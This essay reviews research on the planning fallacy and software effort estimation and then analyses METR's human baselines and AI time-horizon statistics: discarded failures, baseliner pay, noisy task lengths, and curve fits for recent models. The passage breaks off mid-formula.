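A rival explanation is that people do consult the past but remember it as quicker than it was. Karl von Vierordt reported in 1868 that people tend to remember long intervals as shorter than they were and short ones as longer, so even a careful comparison with past projects would make forecasts for long tasks too optimistic. The tutorial students don't fit this explanation well. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline but finished the tutorial several days before its deadline, so forecasts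 based on those memories would have been too pessimistic. But these memories were of when they finished, so the students could still have misremembered how long they worked.

Economists add that people spread their effort badly over time. Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, include missed deadlines and last-minute work in the planning fallacy, along with optimistic beliefs. A student may correctly estimate how many hours an assignment will take and still miss the deadline by starting late.

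People are less optimistic when they forecast other people's work. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when the unprompted tutorial students would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days, and the actual figure was 6.8. About half of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. Yet observers who saw only the student's plans still predicted 8.0 days. They were much more likely than the students to think of things that could go wrong, so ignoring past experience can't fully explain the students' optimism.

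### Overruns in software projects

Software projects are the best-studied case outside the laboratory because companies keep records of estimated and actual effort. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that average overruns were 30–40%. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported an average cost overrun of 89%, far above the figures in the other surveys. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, a magazine article reprinted by InfoQ, puts the average overrun at about 30% and finds little change in accuracy since the 1980s.

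Estimators with no bias could produce these overruns, so the overruns alone don't show the planning fallacy. Someone who knows the effort distribution in Jørgensen's simulated project perfectly, and always reports its most likely value, will overrun 69% of the time, and the average effort will be 46% above the estimate. Both numbers are close to what the surveys found. (Jørgensen's figure of 12% for the same estimator is lower than 46% because he divided by the actual effort.)

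Competition for contracts has a similar effect. Suppose five firms estimate the same job, and their errors average zero on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 28%. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be 25% too low. If the customer picks the cheapest firm, the project will overrun by about a third, even though the firms as a group weren't optimistic.

Sometimes nobody believes the recorded estimate. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, reports that companies often fail to distinguish between bids meant to win the job, plans meant to motivate people, and forecasts of the most likely effort. He repeats an imagined conversation in which a programmer estimates six weeks, her boss is appalled, and she says four weeks might be possible. If the work took six weeks, the record would show an overrun against the four-week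 estimate, although she had forecast six.

### Intervals, anchors and wording

Intervals give better evidence of overconfidence, because the stated probability fixes how often they should contain the result. In one experiment that Jørgensen reviews, students' 90% intervals for programming effort contained the result about 60% of the time. Assuming the intervals were centred correctly and the errors were log-normal, the intervals were about half as wide on the log scale as they should have been. In several industrial projects, fewer than half of the results fell between the estimators' "minimum" and "maximum". Those estimators hadn't stated a probability, but it's hard to interpret "minimum" and "maximum" sensibly in a way that allows so many misses.

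People may make their ranges too narrow partly because they start from their best estimate and don't move far enough away from it. They may also narrow the range to look competent. Jørgensen and a colleague set the range mechanically, for example from half to double the estimate, and asked how likely the result was to fall inside it, instead of asking for a range that was 90% certain. On a set of maintenance tasks, this brought stated confidence significantly closer to the share of results that actually fell inside the range.

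*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, even when the number is worthless. In another experiment in Jørgensen's review, software professionals learned what a customer expected a system to cost. The experimenters said that the customer knew nothing about realistic costs and told the professionals to ignore the figure. The figure still strongly affected their estimates, by more than they realised.

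Warning people about anchoring helps only a little. In their 2018 book on time prediction, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a seminar at which they explained anchoring to software professionals and then asked how productive they had been on their last project. One group first had to say whether it was more than one line of code per hour, and the other whether it was less than 200. The organisers warned both groups that this first question was meant to mislead them. The first group's average answer was still only 12.4 lines per hour, while the second's was 35.2. A difference that large in a forecast would make the same project look like one month of work or nearly three.

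The wording of a question can change an estimate even when it doesn't suggest a number. The British Psychological Society describes a 2011 paper by Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen that compares asking how long a piece of work will take with asking how much work will fit into a given time. People judge small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large, so a small job seems to need a lot of time and a short period seems to have room for a lot of work. As a result, people given a short period promise too much. A team that plans in two-week blocks may be more optimistic than one that adds up the time for each job.

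Comparing the effort of two projects in percentages can produce contradictory estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that one group of professionals, asked for project A's effort as a percentage of project B's, gave an average answer of 78%. A second group, asked for B as a percentage of A, answered 70%. Together, these answers imply that each project is smaller than the other, which is impossible. Another group, which gave the difference in hours, produced more sensible estimates.

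Asking people to forecast the ideal case before the most likely one seems useful. People's "realistic" forecasts are usually very close to their forecasts for ideal conditions, and in one experiment a quarter of participants gave the same number for both. Asking software professionals for the ideal case first raised their forecasts of the most likely case by 30%, and the higher forecasts were more realistic in that setting.

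### Short and long tasks

Researchers often report that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Much of this could be the regression trap, in which grouping tasks by how long they actually took makes even calibrated forecasts look too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. In the coursework study, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.36. With that correlation, a calibrated forecaster's predictions would rise by only 1.3 days, on average, for every ten extra days the work took.

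A fair test must vary the size of the task without sorting by the result. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe two experiments that do this. In one, participants forecast six small office jobs, such as delivering letters and making phone calls. One group gave a single total for the first three jobs and separate forecasts for the last three, and another group did the reverse. Each set of jobs therefore had both a combined forecast and separate forecasts to add up.

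For the two sets, the separate forecasts were 9% and 10% too high, and the combined ones were 2% and 5% too high. In the second experiment, where people tended to guess low, the separate forecasts were 0% and 8% too low, and the combined ones were 13% and 26% too low. So people allow proportionally less time for bigger pieces of work.

The effect is modest, though. If forecasts grow as a power of task length, $f \propto t^k$, and the three jobs are equally long, splitting the work into three multiplies the total forecast by $3^{1-k}$. The average increases were about 6% and 19%, which gives $k$ = 0.95 and 0.84. On log scales, $k$ is the slope of forecast against task length, and both values are far closer to 1 than the slopes that the trap alone can produce. When a plot of forecasts against actual times has a very shallow slope, the trap probably accounts for most of the shallowness. These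 experiments covered only small office jobs, and a real size effect could be larger for work that takes months.

### Remedies and their measured effects

*Reference-class forecasting* applies Kahneman and Tversky's diagnosis. The forecaster starts from the distribution of how long similar finished projects took, instead of from a plan. The third condition of the tutorial experiment was a version of this, and it cut the average bias from 1.3 days to 0.1. But individual forecasts didn't become more accurate. The typical miss was 1.8 days without prompting and 1.9 days with it, because some students had become too pessimistic. The method would help an organisation that plans many projects and needs the total to be right, but not a customer waiting for one project.

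Having records from the same organisation seems to matter more than whether an expert or a formal model makes the forecast. Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared software experts with formal models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models, and five found no difference. The experts did better in all four experiments where nobody had adjusted the model to the organisation. In the four with adjusted models, the models did at least as well, although three of those experiments used students as the experts. A comparison of 14 student projects found no gain in accuracy from access to a database of past projects.

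Forecasters can also easily choose a bad comparison. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that finished a software project on time with an exceptionally skilled team, then used that project's duration to forecast a similar one. The new project had an ordinary team and overran badly. Their rule of thumb is to average the time the closest comparison took with the time implied by the typical rate for a broader set. For example, if a similar hike took five hours but your usual pace implies three, the forecast is four.

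*Breaking a task into parts* mostly makes forecasts longer, so it helps when they were too short. In the office experiments, it removed most of the underestimation in one case and worsened the overestimation in the other. Evidence from software is mixed. One study found that professionals who added up the parts were more optimistic than those who estimated the whole, perhaps because they forgot some parts. Checklists address that problem. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite projects whose forecasts were on average 10% too low with a checklist and 38% too low without one. But the project teams chose whether to use checklists, so better-run projects may account for some of the gap.

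*Combining estimators* has better support. Averaging cancels out individual errors but leaves any optimism that everyone shares. Discussion could in principle reduce that too, by bringing up forgotten work. In a controlled experiment, unstructured group discussion made software professionals less optimistic (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004). In "planning poker", estimators reveal their numbers at the same time, those with the highest and lowest explain their reasoning, and everyone estimates again. At one company that adopted it, the median error fell from 50% to 33%. Groups of students, however, became more optimistic after discussion, perhaps because they talked mostly about how they would succeed, whereas professionals may know more about what tends to go wrong.

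*Feedback on past accuracy* does surprisingly little to improve forecasts. Learning that the last estimate was 30% too low doesn't show why it was too low. Jørgensen finds no improvement in accuracy from such feedback in software, and little in other fields. In an unpublished experiment by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, students spent seven days forecasting how long Sudoku puzzles would take them, trying to solve them, and learning their times. Many kept predicting that they would match or beat their best time so far, including one who had failed to finish a puzzle within the 60-minute limit.

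Feedback on past errors improves judgements of how uncertain an estimate is, especially when someone other than the estimator makes them. Software developers given a history of past errors remained strongly overconfident about their own estimates, while colleagues given the same history judged the uncertainty of those estimates much more realistically. It would be sensible for the developer to provide the estimate and for a colleague with the records of past errors to provide the uncertainty interval.

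### What project records leave out

A company's records may show 1,000 hours estimated and 1,400 spent without showing whether the planned work changed. If the customer asked for more features after the estimate, the original forecast could have been perfect. Conversely, the government project with the ordinary team had to drop part of its planned scope to avoid a complete failure, so its recorded overrun understates how wrong the forecast was. Companies also differ in what they count as effort. Jørgensen and Boehm, in *Software Development Effort Estimation*, discuss records that differ in which phases they cover, whether they include training and overtime, and whether they count work such as quality assurance.

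An estimate can also change the work it predicts. If it is too low, the team may cut corners to meet it, and if it is too high, they may use the spare time for polish that nobody requested. Either way, the forecast looks accurate. Jørgensen cites a simulation in which software project managers made an over-optimistic estimate more accurate by adjusting the work to fit it. But a study of 145 maintenance tasks concluded that the estimates had not influenced the effort.

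A private forecast apparently has little influence on when people finish until someone turns it into a deadline. In the tutorial experiment, Buehler and colleagues randomly assigned students deadlines for an hour of work. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1 days. The exercise that raised students' forecasts by a day and a half made no significant difference to when they finished. Companies routinely turn estimates into deadlines, which makes it harder to interpret Moløkken-Østvold's finding that projects with flexible development methods have smaller overruns. Those teams may forecast better, or they may just find it easier to adjust what they deliver.

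Cancelled projects usually drop out of the data, and they are unlikely to have been going well. For example, if a company had perfect median forecasts for 100 projects and finished them all, 50 would overrun. If it cancels the 20 with the worst overruns, 30 of the remaining 80 will overrun, or about 38%. Anyone looking only at the finished projects would conclude that the company's forecasts were too cautious.

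## Timing people on benchmark tasks

Benchmarks give everyone the same task and use a program to check the result, so a change of plan can't be mistaken for a bad forecast, as it can in a company's records. METR calls each timed attempt by a person a *human baseline*. It uses these times as task lengths because how long a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it, as METR explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the method. But the times also depend on whom METR hires, how it pays them, and what it does with failed attempts.

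### The tasks and the hours

METR's first suite, from 2025, had 170 tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | What people do | Human completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | About 1 minute to 30 hours |
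| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) | 7 | AI research and development | At least 8 hours |

HCAST matters most because it supplies nearly all the tasks that take between one minute and eight hours. Some of them don't involve programming, such as one family in which people look up simple facts on Wikipedia.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were attempts at SWAA tasks, which take seconds, so together they lasted only an hour or two. People succeeded in 236 of them, or 95%. The other 558 attempts, at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, averaged about four and a half hours, and only 51% succeeded. METR therefore had to decide what to infer about a task's length from a failed attempt far more often for long tasks than for short ones.

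### From an attempt to a task length

METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay criticizing the method, Nathan Witkin reports that 140 people made 563 attempts across all of HCAST, about four each. The baseliners typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. On its measurements page, METR says they averaged about five years of relevant experience, and that those who did software tasks had more than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

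The baseliners generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, describes the people being timed as working under constant scrutiny. They were allowed to drop a task when they weren't making progress, and had an incentive to do so. Most attempts ended within eight hours.

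A program then scored the result. This holds people and AI agents to the same standard, but METR can only use tasks whose answers a program can check. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times.

That leaves about three successful times per task. METR's spread between single attempts is 0.78 in natural logarithms, so the geometric mean of three times has a standard error of 0.78/√3 = 0.45. The 95% interval for a task's length therefore runs from the mean divided by 2.4 to the mean multiplied by 2.4. If three people average two hours on a task, the interval for the typical time for such people is 50 minutes to almost five hours.

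### Keeping only the successes

Discarding failures makes a task look shorter if people fail because they run out of time. Suppose the time a skilled person needs for a task is log-normal with a median of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, and every attempt stops at 8 hours. Let $m$ be the median, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $c$ the time limit. The successful attempts have a geometric mean of

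$$m\,\exp\!\left(-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{\Phi(a)}\right),\qquad a=\frac{\ln(c/m)}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of it that lies below $a$. Here $a$ = ln(0.8)/0.7 = −0.319, so $\Phi(a)$ = 0.375 and $\varphi(a)$ = 0.379. The exponent is −0.7 × 0.379/0.375 = −0.708, and the geometric mean is 10 × $e^{-0.708}$, or about 4.9 hours. The recorded length is half the true median.

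The size of the error depends on how long the task is:

| True median | Attempts that finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 10 hours | 37% | 4.9 hours |
| 20 hours | 10% | 5.8 hours |
| 40 hours | 1% | 6.3 hours |

The measured time for a two-hour task is almost right. But if anyone managed to finish a 40-hour task in time, its measured time would be only 28% longer than that of a 10-hour task. Most tasks that long would get no measured time. With three attempts, a 20-hour task has a 74% chance of producing no success, and METR then has to estimate its length some other way. According to the contributor's notes, too, baselines are likely to be at least slightly too low, especially for harder tasks.

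In its January note on the limits of its measurements, METR explains that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. When that's true, it is a good reason to leave them out. If someone does three hours of competent work and then loses the result to a technical fault, it would be wrong to treat the attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. This mistake can be as serious as the one in the table. If half of all attempts fail this way just as the work is finished, regardless of how long they took, the successes alone give the right median. A survival analysis that counted every failure as an unfinished attempt would give the 75th percentile as the median, which is 60% too long when the standard deviation is 0.7.

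The right correction therefore lies somewhere between ignoring all the failures and counting all of them, depending on why people failed. Recording the reason for each failure ("ran out of time", "gave up", "technical fault") would help more in choosing the correction than a more sophisticated formula would.

METR accepts in the note that counting failures would increase its estimates of task length. It thinks that different conventions for baseline times, including this one, could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and says that consistency mattered most. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The treatment of failures alone may therefore change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, which METR gave only as a lower bound.

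### Lengths that nobody measured

All but 21 of the tasks in the 2025 suite had at least one human baseline. The gaps were mostly a problem at the top of the range, and they grew when METR released its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026:

| | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured times | 6 | 5 |

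The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number of those with measured times fell by one. METR also revised the human time of 26 existing tasks. The new suite reduced the statistical uncertainty about the best AI systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. These limits come from resampling the tasks and the AI's attempts at them, with each task's length taken as given, so they don't account for possible errors in the estimated lengths of 26 of the 31 long tasks.

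METR bases its estimated task lengths on experts' judgement or on the time someone took while testing that the task worked. The HCAST contributor writes that nobody ever completed his own task as a baseline, from which METR could infer only that it was hard. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours his playtester reported. He writes that he doesn't quite trust the baselines and "really, really" doesn't trust the estimates.

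His distrust is reasonable for single tasks, but errors in different directions partly cancel over a whole suite. An error shared by all the long tasks wouldn't cancel. According to METR's January note, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

Experiments on ordinary forecasting suggest that such an error could make estimates for long tasks too low. In the office-job experiments that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, forecasts grew roughly in proportion to task length raised to a power between 0.84 and 0.95. If experts judged one-hour tasks correctly but followed the same pattern over a much wider range of lengths, they would estimate a 100-hour task at 48 to 79 hours. Office jobs such as delivering letters are very different from machine-learning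 research, though, and the experts may have better reference points.

Measured times are scarce in large part because they are expensive to collect. If half of all attempts fail, as in the existing data, three successes on a 100-hour task would take about six attempts, or 600 hours. At $75 an hour, that comes to $45,000 before bonuses, and thirty such tasks would cost $1.35 million. At the same rate, all 2,529 hours of baselines in the 2025 paper would cost about $190,000. The expense also influences which tasks METR writes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that do would make baselines more expensive to collect.

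METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

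Estimates for tasks like these can be checked against timed attempts where both exist. The estimators should give their numbers before seeing any times, and the log errors then show the average bias and the spread. But this check only works for tasks that somebody has finished, and estimates are needed for tasks that nobody has tried. An estimator who is accurate on ten-hour tasks that three people completed may still be far off on an untried 100-hour task.

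Open-ended tasks are harder to time than tasks like fixing a bug, because they have no definite end. One task in the November update asks for the design of a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. (They found none of the AI-designed ones useful.) A person can always spend another day improving the design, so the task has no set length until METR decides how good the result must be, and a higher standard makes it longer.

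### Whose time counts

Task lengths also depend heavily on whom METR times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on tasks as the maintainers of METR's own code did. If that ratio held for tasks of every length, measuring in maintainers' time would lower every AI system's horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. METR found that horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, so this is equivalent to 10 to 18 months of progress.

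The ratio probably doesn't hold for tasks of every length. The folder bug would suggest that skilled professionals type and think 16 times more slowly than maintainers, which is hard to believe. A fixed period of roughly 80 minutes to learn the code and its tools would better explain the times for both that bug and the comments in ten files. An extra 80 minutes makes a 5-minute job 17 times as long but an 8-hour job only 17% longer. Two issues are too few to establish this, and a large project might take days to learn.

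METR accepts on its measurements page that this missing context probably makes its task lengths too long for an expert. The January note also points out that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, and says METR was aware of this estimate.

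Missing context makes tasks look too long, whereas discarding failures under an eight-hour time limit makes them look too short. If learning the code takes a roughly fixed amount of time, the first error mostly affects short tasks and the second mostly affects long ones. Together they narrow the range of measured task lengths, so an AI system that moves from short tasks to long ones appears to have improved less than it would if tasks were measured in maintainers' time.

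The time labels on SWE-bench Verified provide a rough test because they mostly leave out the time needed to learn the code. Annotators read each issue and, without timing anyone, chose a band for how long an experienced engineer would take to fix it after a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these labels and found a doubling time of under three months, compared with about seven months on their own tasks.

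Leaving out the learning time could produce a difference of this size. Suppose a contractor needs an extra 30 minutes on every task to understand the code. A repair labelled 10 minutes then takes 40, and one labelled two hours takes two and a half. The second repair is 3.6 doublings longer than the first according to the labels, but only 1.9 doublings longer in contractor time. If AI systems take a year to progress from the first repair to the second, their horizon doubles every 3.3 months measured by the labels and every 6.3 months measured by contractor time.

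However, the seven-month doubling time covers models going back to 2019, whereas the SWE-bench results cover only recent ones. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days in the 2025 suite and 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from comparing different years, and the labels are weak evidence of any further disagreement.

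Many other benchmarks have human times no better than these. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) rates each benchmark by the quality of its human data. The best data come from people attempting every task, the next best from approximate annotations or attempts at a random sample of tasks, and the worst are only estimates of how long the tasks take. For science questions, competition maths and software, the post reports time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes that double every two to six months.

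METR's defenders cite this agreement as support for the original trend. Witkin disagrees in a comment at Transformer, the publication that carried his essay. He argues that annotators guessed many of the times, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. He's right that several benchmarks with the same flaws are weaker evidence than several independent ones. But guessed times and measured times have different sources of error. An annotator has no eight-hour limit and no hourly pay, so similar trends from both make it less likely that METR's baselining procedure created its trend. The similar trends are little evidence about the effect of unrealistic tasks or targeted training, which all the benchmarks may share.

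Some measured times may also reflect help from AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a machine-learning benchmark, notes that people attempting the RE-Bench tasks could use language models. AI help should make people faster, which would shorten the measured task lengths and lower the AI systems' measured horizons. WeirdML's own task lengths are meant to describe a median AI researcher working without AI, but they are a language model's estimates, not measured times.

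### The argument over sample and pay

Witkin's main objection is to the people METR timed. He calculates that there were about three successful baselines per task, many of them from the same people, all drawn from one social network. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from such a group to all software engineers, let alone to all people.

This objection is about both sample size and selection. The small number of people per task matters less than it seems. With only three attempts, the estimated length of a single task is very uncertain, but if the errors are independent, the error in the average over 100 tasks is ten times smaller, or about 5%. METR writes in its January note that adding independent noise to the baseline times had minimal impact on its results, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

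Timing more tasks, or more people from the same pool, doesn't reduce the selection problem. If METR's contacts are unusually fast, every task looks too short. METR doesn't claim to measure the average engineer, though. It describes its baseliners as skilled professionals with little knowledge of the project, and a reader can take the horizon as a comparison with people like that. Witkin shows that the comparison doesn't extend to humans in general, although many people read the chart that way.

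His other objection is that METR paid by the hour, so people who took longer earned more. Slow work would make the tasks look longer and the AI systems look better. The bonuses complicate this. Everyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. Whoever finished fastest received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. Suppose three people on $75 an hour all succeed at a task, in 2, 4 and 6 hours:

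| | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $150 | $300 | $450 |
| Bonus for success | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Bonus for being fastest | $300 | – | – |
| Total | $600 | $450 | $600 |
| Total per hour worked | $300 | $113 | $100 |

The slowest person earns as much for the task as the fastest. So Witkin has a point about anyone who has no other work to go to and doesn't expect to win the speed bonus. An extra hour earns that person $75, plus $12.50 because it raises the average that the success bonus depends on. But someone who can start another paid task afterward earns the most by finishing quickly.

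Witkin infers from the incentives that people worked slowly, but doesn't show that they did. The HCAST contributor's account of constant scrutiny suggests that this would have been hard to do on a large scale. The pay also encourages people to give up when they are stuck, since both bonuses require success. This shortens the measured task lengths rather than lengthening them, because the average leaves out the people who struggle and give up.

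If slow working inflated all the times by the same factor, it would inflate every horizon by that factor too and leave the doubling time unchanged. METR defends its method largely on this basis. In its January note, METR puts more weight on the long-run trend than on the exact horizon of any one model, and says that even errors that grow with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler's results broadly support this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, while an error the size of the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

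Witkin also objects that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which AI models have probably seen in training. He could match 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite to METR's own ratings of this risk. Eleven of those 35 contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. Timing people more accurately wouldn't fix this, because a model that has memorised the answer to a two-hour task hasn't shown that it can do two hours of human work.

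ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, as long tasks do under an eight-hour limit. Unlike a uniform error, this could change the doubling time. He couldn't test for this bias without knowing which person attempted which task, and he has asked METR for that data.

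## Statistical models linking human task time to AI success

The horizon curve uses a task's length to forecast the probability that an AI system will succeed at it. A fair test of the curve is how well it predicts results on tasks that weren't used to fit it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test that, for each AI system, left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family. Of about a dozen ways to fit a curve, a logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted best. The model behind METR's published horizons is more complex because it gives each system its own slope, which apparently adds more noise than information.

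Task length leaves much of the variation in AI success unexplained. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If the shared-slope curve gave the right probabilities and the attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they actually do so 83% of the time. A system can usually either do a task consistently or not do it at all, for reasons that the task's length doesn't capture.

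Task length can be a much weaker predictor of AI success outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point to weak links between human time and AI success in METR's own work on video understanding and in a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR also mentions in its January note that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of priced software jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and METR doesn't know why it didn't predict success there.

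### What noisy task lengths do to the curve

Suppose an AI system can do every task that takes people less than four hours and none that takes longer. If the recorded lengths are noisy, some three-hour tasks will be listed as six-hour tasks and some six-hour tasks as three-hour ones. Plotted against recorded length, the system's success rate will then fall gradually instead of dropping from 100% to zero at four hours. This makes the estimated 80% horizon too low, because the system fails some long tasks that were recorded as short.

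The 50% horizon can also shift. Few tasks in the suite really take 16 hours, so a task recorded as taking 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose recorded time is too high than a longer one whose recorded time is too low. A strong system then gets credit for 16-hour work when it completes a task that really takes ten hours.

If true log lengths are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the fitted horizon $H$ relates to the true horizon $h$ by

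$$\log H = \mu + \frac{\log h-\mu}{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, noise pushes every estimated horizon away from the middle of the suite. For example, if a suite has a typical length of 15 minutes, a standard deviation of three doublings, and noise of one doubling, then $\lambda$ = 9/10. A system with a true horizon of eight hours is 5 doublings above the middle, but the fit places it 5.56 doublings above, at 11.8 hours. The fit would underestimate the horizon of a system whose true horizon is below 15 minutes.

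The noise in METR's actual task lengths is about this large. METR finds that 80% of its estimated lengths fall within a factor of 4 of the true value, and most of its longest tasks rely on these estimates. To gauge the effect, METR used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 noisy data sets at each noise level, and tracked how the horizon changed. It then extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

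The 12-hour figure is therefore probably too high, but METR can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. A cruder check, which counts every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the other direction by making long tasks look too short, and METR's post doesn't adjust for it. Nobody has corrected for both errors at once, so it's unclear whether the net error makes the best systems look too strong or too weak.

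### Why the strongest systems are the hardest to place

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks on which it mostly fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Two quite different curves can then fit about equally well:

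| Human completion time | Horizon 12 hours, slope 0.6 | Horizon 66 hours, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 83% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 77% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 65% |
| 64 hours | 19% | 50% |

Up to four hours, the curves differ by at most about 5 percentage points. They separate clearly only on much longer tasks, and this suite had none over 30 hours. On most conventional benchmarks, the best systems all score near 100% once the tasks become too easy, whereas on METR's the upper limit of the estimated horizon rises sharply.

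The table also shows why failures on trivial tasks can *raise* a system's 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a system fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task time. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change strictly improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

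A mistake in METR's own fitting also made every curve slightly too shallow. Until 3 March 2026, its program penalised steep slopes, a form of *regularisation*, which statisticians use to keep estimates away from extremes. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% horizons in general. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but it affects the trend because the latest points fell much more than the earlier ones.

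The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours (presumably the value before the correction) to 8 or 20 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, the corrected figure fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models changed by only 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems. The fall shows that a handful of tasks can account for several hours of the estimated horizon, but if METR is right, it isn't evidence of cheating.

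This problem predates Opus 4.6. The leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and the forum user shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in that range in the original suite. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

### The shape of the curve and the 80% horizon

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other shapes have a more natural interpretation. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that an AI agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success would then halve with every additional $h$ of task length, as in radioactive decay: $p = 2^{-t/h}$. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull, which can be written as

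$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

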